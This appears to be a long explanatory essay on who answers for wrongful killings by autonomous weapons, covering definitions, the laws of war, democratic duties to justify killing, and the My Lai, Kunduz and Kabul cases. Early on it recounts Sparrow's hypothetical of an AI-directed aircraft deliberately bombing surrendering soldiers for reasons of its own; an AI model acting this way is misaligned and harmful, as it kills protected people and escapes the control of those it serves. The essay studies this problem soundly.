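# Who answers for killing when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, and what reasons the public is owed

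## What does it mean to answer for a killing in war?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and more capable ones are in development. Philosophers, lawyers and governments have long argued about these weapons. Soldiers who kill can explain their actions to a commander, a court, the families of the dead and the citizens in whose name they fight. When a machine picks the target, it is less clear who can give that explanation.

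The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives an early and influential example in *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who pose no threat, have laid down their weapons and have clearly shown that they want to surrender. In Sparrow's story, the machine acts for reasons and with full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it might have acted to frighten the troops looking on, test its weapons or even avenge other robots lost in battle. None of these reasons would justify the killing, and a human being who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the killing. He considers the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft into action and the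 machine itself, and argues that none of them is a suitable defendant.

No weapon in service resembles this aircraft, and Sparrow did not claim that one did. He thought that "fire and forget" missiles raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He worried about later machines that would form and revise their own beliefs and learn from experience. The case is still useful because it rules out accident, the explanation that so often ends the inquiry after a bad strike. The bombing was plainly wrong, but no one is obviously responsible for it. The officer can explain why he launched the aircraft but not why it bombed men who had surrendered, since he neither ordered nor wanted that. If someone owes an explanation for the bombing, the case leaves open who that is, what they must explain, and to whom.

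### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

A person can be "responsible" for a death in several senses. The weakest is having caused it. The aircraft caused the deaths in Sparrow's case, and the officer who launched it and the engineers who built it caused them less directly. But causing a death is not enough to deserve blame, since a loose roof tile can cause one too. Sparrow therefore sets causal responsibility aside and looks for someone who is morally and legally responsible.

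A person is morally responsible for an act when their relation to it makes praise, blame or punishment fitting. This normally requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. The officer's position is awkward because he controlled the launch but not the choice of victims. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

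Legal liability depends on what the law attaches consequences to, and it need not follow blame. A commander can behave shabbily without breaking any law, and an employer can owe damages for an accident that he did nothing to bring about. Even the bill for a murder can go to someone other than the murderer. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, recalls Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted of his own accord and outside the chain of command. (A payment of this kind does not always concede a legal duty to pay, but it does show a state taking on the cost of a crime that it did not order.)

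Accountability is the duty to explain and defend one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), the ethicist Esther Reed describes it more briefly as "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum". Accountability comes before the verdict and does not depend on it. An officer who convinces an inquiry that a death was an unforeseeable accident has fully accounted for it and is cleared of blame. A soldier who murders a prisoner with no witnesses is to blame but has not accounted for the killing to anyone.

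Reed draws on the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's view that one person answers before the law for what he did to another because both belong to the same community, typically a nation-state. This view is harder to apply in war, where the person who kills and the person killed usually belong to different states and no single body represents both. An account of a wartime killing may therefore have to go to several forums, and four of them matter most.

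Superiors in the chain of command are usually the quickest to demand an account of a killing. They can require a report, open an investigation, and discipline the people involved or take away their command. Military, civilian and international courts consider whether anyone broke the law. Reed uses "forensic accountability" for the duty to inform such an authority and justify oneself to it, with judges and prosecutors to investigate.

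The victims' side consists of the survivors, the families of the dead and the state or community they belong to. Sparrow holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know why their people died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He considers this part of the minimum respect that enemies owe each other, and thinks that refusing it treats people "like vermin". But this forum has the least power, because the relatives of an enemy's dead can seldom impose consequences on anyone and mostly depend on courts, diplomats or publicity to do it for them.

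The citizens in whose name the armed forces fight are the last of the four. They can vote a government out over a war if they know enough about it. Reed's notion of political accountability is narrower. It concerns the duty of states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, to make rules that courts could then apply. These states owe that duty to one another and to the people they represent.

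An answer that satisfies one audience may be worthless to another. A commander might accept that "the system operated within its approved area," but a court would want to know who had checked that the area held no civilians, and a widow would want to know why her husband was the one killed.

### Autonomous weapons, targeting software and drones

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from machines that are not autonomous weapons, so it matters which machine is being discussed. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which defends ships against incoming threats, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, describe it in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). The Pentagon fielded it and the Army's Patriot missile system in the 1980s, and both can detect and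 fire at a threat faster than any human.

Targeting software finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve, but it does not fire. Horowitz and Kahn's example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. They insist that such tools are not weapon systems. People review each target and, if they approve it, pass it to the operators of a weapon, which may itself be autonomous.

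A remotely piloted drone is an unmanned aircraft whose operator chooses the target and releases the weapon from a distance. The best-known example is the Predator, from which American forces launched missiles during the invasion of Afghanistan. A person picks the Predator's targets, as in a crewed bomber, but the term "autonomous weapon" has been used loosely enough to include it. In 2007 Sparrow listed uninhabited combat aircraft, including the Predator, among existing autonomous weapons, while adding that most such technology still needed some human supervision. Evidence about drones is therefore relevant to how autonomous weapons affect a country whose own soldiers are out of danger, but is of little use for studying what happens when no person chose the target.

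Two common phrases describe a person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, as with Maven, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, as with a ship's supervised close-in defence, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can cancel or suspend an attack. Leveringhaus adds a third category, out of the loop, for weapons that involve no operator once deployed. These phrases describe who has authority to do what, but not how much checking a person can do in the time available.

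Governments have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Negotiators in Geneva took up the task a decade ago and have only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons, which falls short of defining them, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Two institutional definitions dominate, and they are similar at their core. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive applies the term to any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from its 2012 wording, but the change matters less than it seems to, because the directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person.

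The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after its initial activation. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. It only has to respond to what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape, movement or weight. Like Horowitz and Kahn, the ICRC excludes targeting software. The two institutions would agree on the Navy's close-in system.

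The ICRC and the US Department of Defense treat mines differently. The ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because, once someone has laid a mine, a weight or movement can set it off without anyone deciding that it should. The Department says its directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines, though a mine could arguably still meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

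Whether mines belong to the category affects how much precedent the problem has. Sparrow pointed to anti-personnel mines as a weapon with which nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. If they do belong, armies have been killing this way for generations, and states have already responded to one version of the problem by first restricting anti-personnel mines and then agreeing to a treaty that prohibits them.

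The person who activates any of these weapons has settled on a description of what to attack but left the particular target open. Leveringhaus imagines a weapon instructed to search for and destroy enemy tanks. It will attack only enemy tanks, but nobody can easily predict which one, where or when. The ICRC makes the same observation about what it calls a "generalized target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Someone who has approved a profile can give reasons for approving it, but will find it harder to give reasons for a particular death.

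### The rules of war

To answer for a killing is to defend it by some standard, and war has two sets of standards, each found in both moral theory and law. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which Leveringhaus treats as the starting point of contemporary just war theory, separates the two sets.

The rules on going to war, known as *jus ad bellum*, concern whether a state may fight at all. Their main legal source is the United Nations Charter, which allows a state to use force in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council. Governments have to answer under these rules. The rules on conduct within war, *jus in bello*, take legal form as international humanitarian law and bind everyone who fights, whichever side has the better cause. Soldiers can follow these rules in a war that their government should never have begun, and a country that is justly defending itself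 can still break them by massacring its prisoners.

Within the rules on conduct, the principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. They may not target civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) treats recognizing surrender as part of this principle, which explains why the bombing in his earlier example is a crime even though every victim was a soldier.

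Proportionality governs the harm that attackers foresee but do not intend. Leveringhaus describes a man who bombs a munitions factory and kills nearby civilians. Their deaths do not help him destroy the factory, and he would have bombed it even if nobody had been there. The attack can still be wrong if the expected harm to them is excessive relative to the military gain. There is no fixed formula for comparing the harm with the gain, so someone has to weigh them.

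Those who plan or decide on an attack bear the duty of precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

The ICRC reads all three rules as presupposing human judgement about particular circumstances. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, commanders have to assess beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. They must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. An earlier edition, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), rejects talk of the weapon making a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it and to carry out the attack, and remains accountable for judging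 whether the attack is lawful. Sparrow's surrender case challenges this position, since the officer's decision to launch may have been lawful even though the bombing was criminal.

### How far such weapons are in use

As of December 2026, weapons that attack without human approval are well established in defence but, by most accounts, little used elsewhere. The ICRC reported in March that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists say that forces in some conflict zones have already used armed drones that can strike independently, but only in select instances and without a widespread rollout. Their statement that use remains limited carries some weight,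 because campaigners for a ban have little reason to play it down. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). That is compatible with the Navy's close-in system only if "AI" excludes the older automation in such weapons. Wider American use is still being planned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in September to prepare the way for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported the latest step on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

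Even one wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon would raise the question of whether any person must answer for it, and the separate question of whether the public gets reasons. A court-martial behind closed doors might convict an officer while the citizens of his country learn nothing about what he did. It is also possible for a government to publish a thorough account of why the weapon fired and still be unable to name anyone who deserves the blame.

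## Why have soldiers had to justify killing to their own society, and how often have they done so?

Soldiers answer first to their commanders and the courts. Political theorists have argued in at least three ways that soldiers must also justify killing to their fellow citizens, and the arguments support rather different duties. The citizens' claim to a justification seems weaker than that of commanders and courts, since an attack abroad has usually killed none of their own people and few of them could judge whether it was lawful.

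### Killing in the citizens' name

The most direct argument starts from the people for whom soldiers fight:

1. The soldiers of a democracy kill in the name of its citizens.
2. Citizens share responsibility for wrongful killing in their name, to the extent that they could have prevented it.
3. They cannot prevent or stop a wrong that they know nothing about.
4. Therefore those who order and carry out the killing owe the citizens an account of it.

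Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, defends the claim that citizens share responsibility. He does not draw the conclusion in this form, because he is asking whom to blame for an unjust war, but his examples lead towards it. He imagines a small democracy where well-informed citizens vote on everything and start an unjust war for economic gain. Those who voted for the war and helped to wage it are guilty of aggression. Citizens who spent the day of the vote in their gardens are not guilty of aggression, but he blames them because their votes might have prevented the war. He blames less severely those who voted against it but did nothing more when marching and organising might have stopped it. The harm is done "in some sense, in my own name", so a citizen stays blameless only by doing all he can to oppose the war, short of accepting frightening risks.

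Real democracies are much bigger, and the officials who run them partly control the news. When they prepare an action secretly or launch it suddenly, Walzer thinks they bear "a kind of regal responsibility" for it, and most ordinary citizens are guilty of bad faith at worst. He places a heavier burden on people with the knowledge and standing to object, such as party leaders, clergy, business executives and intellectuals. His example was the American war in Vietnam.

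This concession is a problem for the argument. If ignorant citizens share little responsibility, a government can relieve them of it by keeping them ignorant, and then it seems to owe them nothing. The argument works only if citizens have a right to be able to answer for their country's wars. Walzer gives this some support when he calls democracy "a way of distributing responsibility". A government that hides its killing takes back responsibility that the constitution gave voters.

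Soldiers matter here because they can account for their killing. In Walzer's view, even conscripts are more than instruments of the army because they sometimes choose whether to kill. He quotes an Israeli officer who said after the Six Day War of 1967 that every soldier had at some stage had to make a moral decision, however quick and modern the fighting. In a separate essay on officers, Walzer describes how that account reaches the public. A field commander is responsible upward, through his superiors and the commander-in-chief, to "the sovereign people", and downward to the soldiers who will suffer for his failures and often for his successes.

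### Reasons that citizens can contest

A second argument does not depend on anyone's guilt, and would hold even for a just war fought without a single crime:

1. A decision to go to war binds every citizen, including those who opposed it.
2. Free and equal people may bind one another only by decisions that they justify with reasons the others can understand and challenge.
3. Therefore a government that goes to war owes its citizens such reasons.

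*What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the opening chapter of a 2004 book by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, sets out a theory whose most basic demand is that citizens and their representatives justify the laws and policies they impose on each other. Neither a majority vote nor a bare appeal to the national interest is a sufficient reason. Officials must state their reasons openly, and ordinary citizens must be able to assess them, so a president could not rest his case on a private revelation from God. Without such reasons, Gutmann told an audience that year, politics is "just a game of power, money and media influence", as Penn Current reported in *Arguing for reason in a name-calling culture* (2004).

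Gutmann and Thompson's main example is the American decision to invade Iraq. From October 2002 the Bush administration argued before Congress and then the United Nations that Saddam Hussein had or would soon have weapons of mass destruction, and that he had supported terrorists. Critics replied that he was a tyrant but no imminent threat. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that this was not a good debate. Each side suspected the other's motives, the invasion of March 2003 cut the argument short, and probably no amount of discussion would have prevented it. But because the government had committed itself to specific reasons, critics could test them afterwards. A primary reason that proves false undermines the justification for the war, and one that proves deceptive also shows a lack of respect for the citizens who heard it.

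The theory allows some secrecy. Citizens could not check the intelligence on Iraq at the time, and Gutmann and Thompson accept that a government may rely on secret evidence if it has good reasons for the secrecy and allows challenges later. Executives may even order secret operations, provided that someone eventually justifies the general practice in open debate. Applied to weapons, this would let a government withhold the details of a strike for a while, but it would eventually have to disclose what its policy was and whether its forces had followed it.

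Many democrats would reject the premise about reasons. On what Gutmann and Thompson call the aggregative view, voting combines people's preferences fairly and nobody has to defend the preferences themselves. A government that won an election on a promise of war would have all the authority it needed. Their reply is that counting preferences gives citizens no way to change one another's minds, or to challenge the method of counting. Even if the reply succeeds, the argument supports a duty to explain wars and policies more clearly than a duty to explain each death. A particular killing binds no citizen. It becomes the public's business as evidence of whether the policy is what the government said it was. (Whether anyone owes a justification to the person killed is a further question.)

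### Cooperation as a brake

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry makes an argument about power in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014):

1. A government cannot fight a conventional war without the cooperation of a great many people.
2. Those people can refuse, and many will want to know what the war is for.
3. Therefore a government that wants to fight has to explain itself to them.

Scarry's subject is nuclear weapons, which one leader and a few subordinates can use without persuading anyone else. They "put the population completely outside the realm of overseeing our entry into war", she said in an interview with Harvard Magazine, *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). The American constitution requires Congress and the citizenry to test any decision to go to war, according to W. W. Norton's summary of *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, and a country whose leader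 can bypass both is a monarchy in this respect. Scarry came to the subject from her earlier work on torture. Torture victims consent to nothing, while conventional war involves consent at many levels, and she concluded that nuclear weapons resemble torture more than war, as Geographical Imaginations' *scarry thoughts* (2014) quotes her.

In an article on the same theme, Scarry cites two philosophers who agree on little else. Kant held that war ought to have the people's consent, and Hobbes, in her reading, held that it already does, because a ruler who used an army to force the people to obey would still need something to force the army. Scarry also traces the idea back to the *Iliad* in *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. Publishers Weekly complained that she spends more than thirty pages on the poem, but granted that those pages show how much the conduct of war depended on soldiers' consent as long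 ago as Homer.

However, people can cooperate in a war without consenting to it. Armies conscript people, drill them until obedience is a habit, and punish refusal. Governments can also obtain willing cooperation with a false story, and the volunteers who invaded Iraq had heard one about weapons of mass destruction. Scarry's argument is best read as the claim that the more people a war needs, the more of them a government must persuade or coerce, and the more chances there are for someone to object or tell others. She wrote about bombs, but replacing most soldiers with machines would also leave fewer people to persuade or coerce, and fewer who might object. The need for cooperation is a separate constraint from the fear of casualties, which may restrain a government even when every soldier is willing to fight.

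### What citizens owe soldiers in return

If citizens want soldiers to fight without first deciding for themselves whether the war is just, they have to give those soldiers some reason to trust the decision. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund works out what would justify that trust. He imagines a jailer named Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man, though the trial was fair and the jurors did their honest best. Jason could let the man escape unnoticed, but Estlund thinks he should carry out the twenty-year sentence. For readers who disagree, he offers a second case, in which an embezzler who stole $1,000 received twenty years when anything over five was indefensible. After the fifth year Jason is holding a man who ought to be free, yet few people would want every jailer to release prisoners according to his own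 view of the proper sentence.

The jailer's duty comes from the trial. Estlund tests this by replacing the trial with a vote on whether people would like the defendant locked up. The vote could be perfectly fair, and the defendant could even take part, but nobody would have looked into his guilt, so the jailer could no longer say that somebody else was taking care of that question.

Soldiers, on this account, are in the jailer's position. They must defer to an order to fight if it comes from a process that makes an honest and competent effort to go to war only when war is just. Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard. He lists signs that a process is failing it: tight limits on public debate, ignorance of the relevant facts, serious official corruption or deception, and too much power in the hands of those eager for war. Most political systems have some of these flaws, so soldiers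 have to judge how bad they are. There is also a limit on how wrong the result may be. If the American system met the standard in 2003, a soldier with good reason to think that Iraq was no threat would still have had to go, as long as the official view was not too unreasonable. If he found that view utterly irrational or dishonest, he might have been free, or even obliged, to refuse.

Citizens therefore owe democratic debate to soldiers as well as to themselves. Estlund concludes that protesters and soldiers have a common cause, because public argument and dissent make a country's mistakes honest ones. Machines don't need assurance that the cause they serve has had a fair hearing, so the more they replace soldiers, the fewer people can demand it.

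*Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* describes Estlund's theory as the most important middle-ground account. On one side are those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls traditionalists, who broadly follow international law. Walzer, the leading example, holds soldiers responsible for how they fight but not for whether the war is just, so he excuses even Erwin Rommel, who fought for Hitler but apparently obeyed the rules of war. On the other side are the revisionists, led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that soldiers in an unjust war kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to live. In his view, ignorance, fear and orders do not make the killing right, though ignorance and fear may reduce the soldiers' blame.

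McMahan had already rejected the kind of argument that Estlund makes. In a 2004 passage that Estlund quotes, McMahan says that some acts are so objectionable that even just and important institutions cannot make them permissible, and that executing a person known to be innocent is certainly one. Estlund replies that either the jailer must also ignore the court, which few people accept, or McMahan must explain why only death makes the difference.

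One possible explanation is that a convict belongs to the community whose court sentenced him, while an enemy soldier never came under the authority that ordered his death. Renzo (2025), who defends a version of the duty to obey, counts this among the features that make the problem especially pressing in war. This difference seriously weakens the analogy with the jailer. But Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, argues that McMahan's position gives institutions too little importance.

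Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, argues that the revisionist position also has consequences that are hard to accept. He imagines a country, Crushia, invading another, Nukraine, with an army mostly of conscripts. Some of the invaders may be neither to blame for the attack nor likely to harm anyone. If only preventing death and injury, or a person's guilt for causing them, can justify killing, the defenders may not shoot these soldiers, even to save their country's independence. Estlund expects many people to find this very implausible. He claims only that both positions have counterintuitive implications, but this does show that the weight of a human life does not settle the matter by itself.

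McMahan and Estlund disagree about who must answer for killing in war. McMahan places this duty on every soldier personally. Estlund, as Lefkowitz (2010) interprets him, thinks soldiers may assess the justice of their war but should not be held accountable if a war that their state believed permissible turns out to be unjust. The people who ran the state's decision-making process must then answer for it. Neither view excuses a soldier who massacres civilians on command.

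### My Lai: murder and one conviction

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting enemy fighters. It found old men, women and children, and murdered between four and five hundred of them, by Walzer's figure. Army investigators later counted 347 dead, and the memorial at the site lists 504 names. Captain Ernest Medina's orders had been ambiguous, and his men disagreed afterwards about what he had told them. But Lieutenant William Calley gave his platoon repeated, unambiguous orders to kill people who were plainly helpless. Some soldiers refused to fire, others ran away, and one shot himself in the foot to get out of the village.

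Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air. He landed between a group of villagers and the advancing Americans, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers out. He then reported what he had seen to his superiors, who covered it up. The Army had announced a victory with 128 enemy dead, and in April the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, reported that about twenty civilians had died by accident in artillery fire and crossfire.

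Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had not been at My Lai, heard about the massacre from men who had, and in March 1969 he wrote to the president, members of Congress and other officials. His letter led to an Army investigation, and the Army charged Calley that September. Most Americans first heard of the case in November, twenty months after the massacre, from the reporter Seymour Hersh and from an Army photographer's pictures of the bodies. The Army then appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to find out why its earlier inquiries had failed. His team interviewed about 400 witnesses and concluded that officers at every level from company to division had suppressed information. The Army did not release the main report to the public until November 1974.

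The trials produced much less than the inquiry. The Army charged several of the enlisted men who obeyed Calley, although Walzer writes that it never did. It tried two sergeants, David Mitchell and Charles Hutto, and courts-martial acquitted both. Other courts-martial acquitted Medina and Henderson. The Army charged fourteen officers over the cover-up but tried only Henderson. Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the division, lost a rank and a medal.

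Only Calley was convicted. In March 1971 a court-martial found him guilty of murdering at least twenty-two civilians and sentenced him to life. He argued that he was following orders. The judge told the jury that this was no defence if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the orders to be unlawful. Within days President Nixon had him moved from the stockade to his own quarters. A general cut the sentence to twenty years, the Secretary of the Army cut it to ten, and Calley was free by November 1974.

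Most of his fellow citizens had wanted this. In a Gallup poll taken after the verdict, about four in five Americans disapproved of it. Many thought he was taking the blame for his superiors, and others thought he had done nothing wrong. Those who argue for giving citizens an account assume that citizens will use it to judge their soldiers, but an informed public may prefer to excuse them.

### Kunduz and Kabul: mistakes without a trial

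The two later cases differ from My Lai mainly in that investigators found the attackers had not known whom they were killing. On 3 October 2015 a crewed American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given American forces its coordinates days earlier.

The military changed its explanation several times in the first week. In April 2016 it published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages, which traced the attack to a series of errors. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description of their target, a Taliban-held compound, and chose the hospital. Shortly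 before firing they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where nobody recognised that they belonged to a protected site.

The military gave sixteen people, one of them a general, administrative penalties ranging from suspension to letters of reprimand and retraining. It did not name them. It acknowledged that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, and it brought no criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières thought the penalties far too light and asked for an independent inquiry, which the United States never agreed to. Walzer would probably have held the crew's superiors responsible, since he is reluctant to blame artillerymen and pilots who rely on assurances about distant targets, and blames "the far-seeing commanders" instead. He also thinks that commanders must take positive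 steps to limit even unintended deaths, and the missing list of protected sites was a failure to do so.

The third attack came from a remotely piloted drone, whose operators followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours on 29 August 2021. American forces were leaving Afghanistan, and a suicide bomber had killed thirteen of them at the airport three days before. The operators believed the driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the attack a "righteous strike" on 1 September. Reporters from the *New York Times* then traced Ahmadi's movements that day and found that he had been running ordinary errands. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted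 that the strike had been a mistake and said he was fully responsible for it.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of law and called the strike "an honest mistake". Estlund uses the same phrase, but his standard requires both good faith and a process built to catch errors, including people whose job is to argue the other side. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody, after the Secretary of Defense had accepted the recommendations of two commanders, one of whom was McKenzie.

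### The human baseline

| | My Lai, 1968 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the military gave its main public account | Over six years (Peers report) | Nearly seven months | 19 days (admission of error) |
| Person named as responsible | Calley, by a court | None of the sixteen penalised | McKenzie, by his own statement |
| Reason given | Orders, according to Calley | Misidentified building | Misread behaviour |
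| Sanction | One murder conviction, about three and a half years in custody, mostly at home | Administrative penalties | None |

The public received a reason in all three cases, but never everything it might have asked for. Sanctions were lighter in the later cases, but murdering prisoners at close range deserves more punishment than misidentifying a building, so the difference does not show that accountability was getting worse. The explanation also came faster. But three cases are too few to make a trend. They all come from the United States, which has a free press, and they are well known because somebody exposed them.

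Two larger collections of records give a better idea of how rare punishment is. In 2006 Nick Turse and Deborah Nelson reported in the *Los Angeles Times* on declassified Army files from Vietnam. Investigators had confirmed 320 incidents of abuse other than My Lai, including massacres, murders, rapes and torture. They had enough evidence to charge 203 soldiers. The Army court-martialled 57 of them and convicted 23, or about one in nine of the 203. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for the *New York Times* drew on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against the Islamic State. None of the assessments recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Officers may have imposed penalties that these files omit, but the public could not have known of them.

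Human soldiers therefore set a low standard of accountability. When they have wrongly killed civilians, their own society has sometimes received an explanation, often late and usually after pressure from outside the chain of command. Soldiers have rarely been punished, and the public has not always wanted them to be. Critics who reject autonomous weapons because nobody would go to prison for their mistakes hold them to a standard that armies do not meet now. Most such mistakes should be compared with Kunduz or Kabul, where people attacked the wrong target in good faith. The deliberate bombing in Sparrow's example should be compared with My Lai.

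Even so, people chose the targets at My Lai, Kunduz and Kabul. Investigators could ask them what they had believed and why, and a court or commander could have punished them more severely. At My Lai, some soldiers also refused to take part, and Thompson turned his guns on his own side. Armies have used these possibilities badly, but a government could have done better without changing how its soldiers fight.

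## When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, is anyone morally responsible?

Philosophers first raised this problem about machines in general. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, whose examples include lifts, a cancer-detection program and Sony's robot dog, but hardly any weapons. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The manufacturer states in the operating manual what a machine will do in normal use, and so passes control to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with signals that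 take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

Responsibility is harder to assign when machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it was not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. When a programmer writes a conventional program line by line, every mistake is the programmer's. The designer of a neural network has less control, because what the network has learned can be seen only in how it behaves, and the designer of software that writes other software has even less. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machines, nobody has enough control to be responsible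 for what they do. He did not want to ban them, since he thought that societies could not manage without them and that morality and law would have to adapt.

Three years later Sparrow drew the opposite practical conclusion for weapons. He also traced the responsibility gap to machines acting for reasons of their own, whereas Matthias traced it to people's inability to predict what machines will do. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, explains that the legal scholar Neha Jain calls the unpredictable kind of autonomy "emergent" and the reasoning kind "strong". Better testing might shrink the gap that comes from unpredictability, but it would not shrink Sparrow's, because the machine would still be the one choosing to kill.

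### Sparrow's argument

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is generally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths that the weapon causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not responsible for its choices.
3. Nor is the commander who sent it into action.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

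Sparrow never states premise 5, but his conclusion depends on it. He supports premise 1 partly by appealing to the respect that enemies owe each other and partly by appealing to consequences. If nobody could identify who was responsible for war crimes, nobody could prosecute those crimes, and he expects armies would then fight much worse wars. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is responsible. Premise 1 rules out a weapon only if the weapon's nature makes such deaths typical.

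Programmers are responsible for a wrongful killing if they were negligent. If they were not, Sparrow gives two reasons to excuse them. First, if they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, and more importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

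Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who orders a barrage accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks the comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and to hit the right ones more reliably than a shell. If it really chooses, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for its choices.

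The remaining candidate is the machine itself. To be responsible, it would have to be a fitting object of punishment, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. People could dock an intelligent machine's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move them to sympathy, and if they would feel they had seriously wronged it should it turn out to be innocent. He believes that no machine will ever meet these conditions. If one did, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

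Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them out do not fully control them, but children do not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. This problem does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks machines could easily end up in the same position, because they could be too autonomous for anyone else to answer for their actions without understanding morality well enough to be responsible themselves.

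An army could decree that the commander is responsible. Sparrow grants that this would make someone answerable for the enemy's dead, but at the risk of a grave injustice to the officer. His argument also applies only to weapons that can choose their own ends but cannot feel pleasure or pain. That range is narrow, as Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, and no weapon in service falls within it.

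### What the commander answers for

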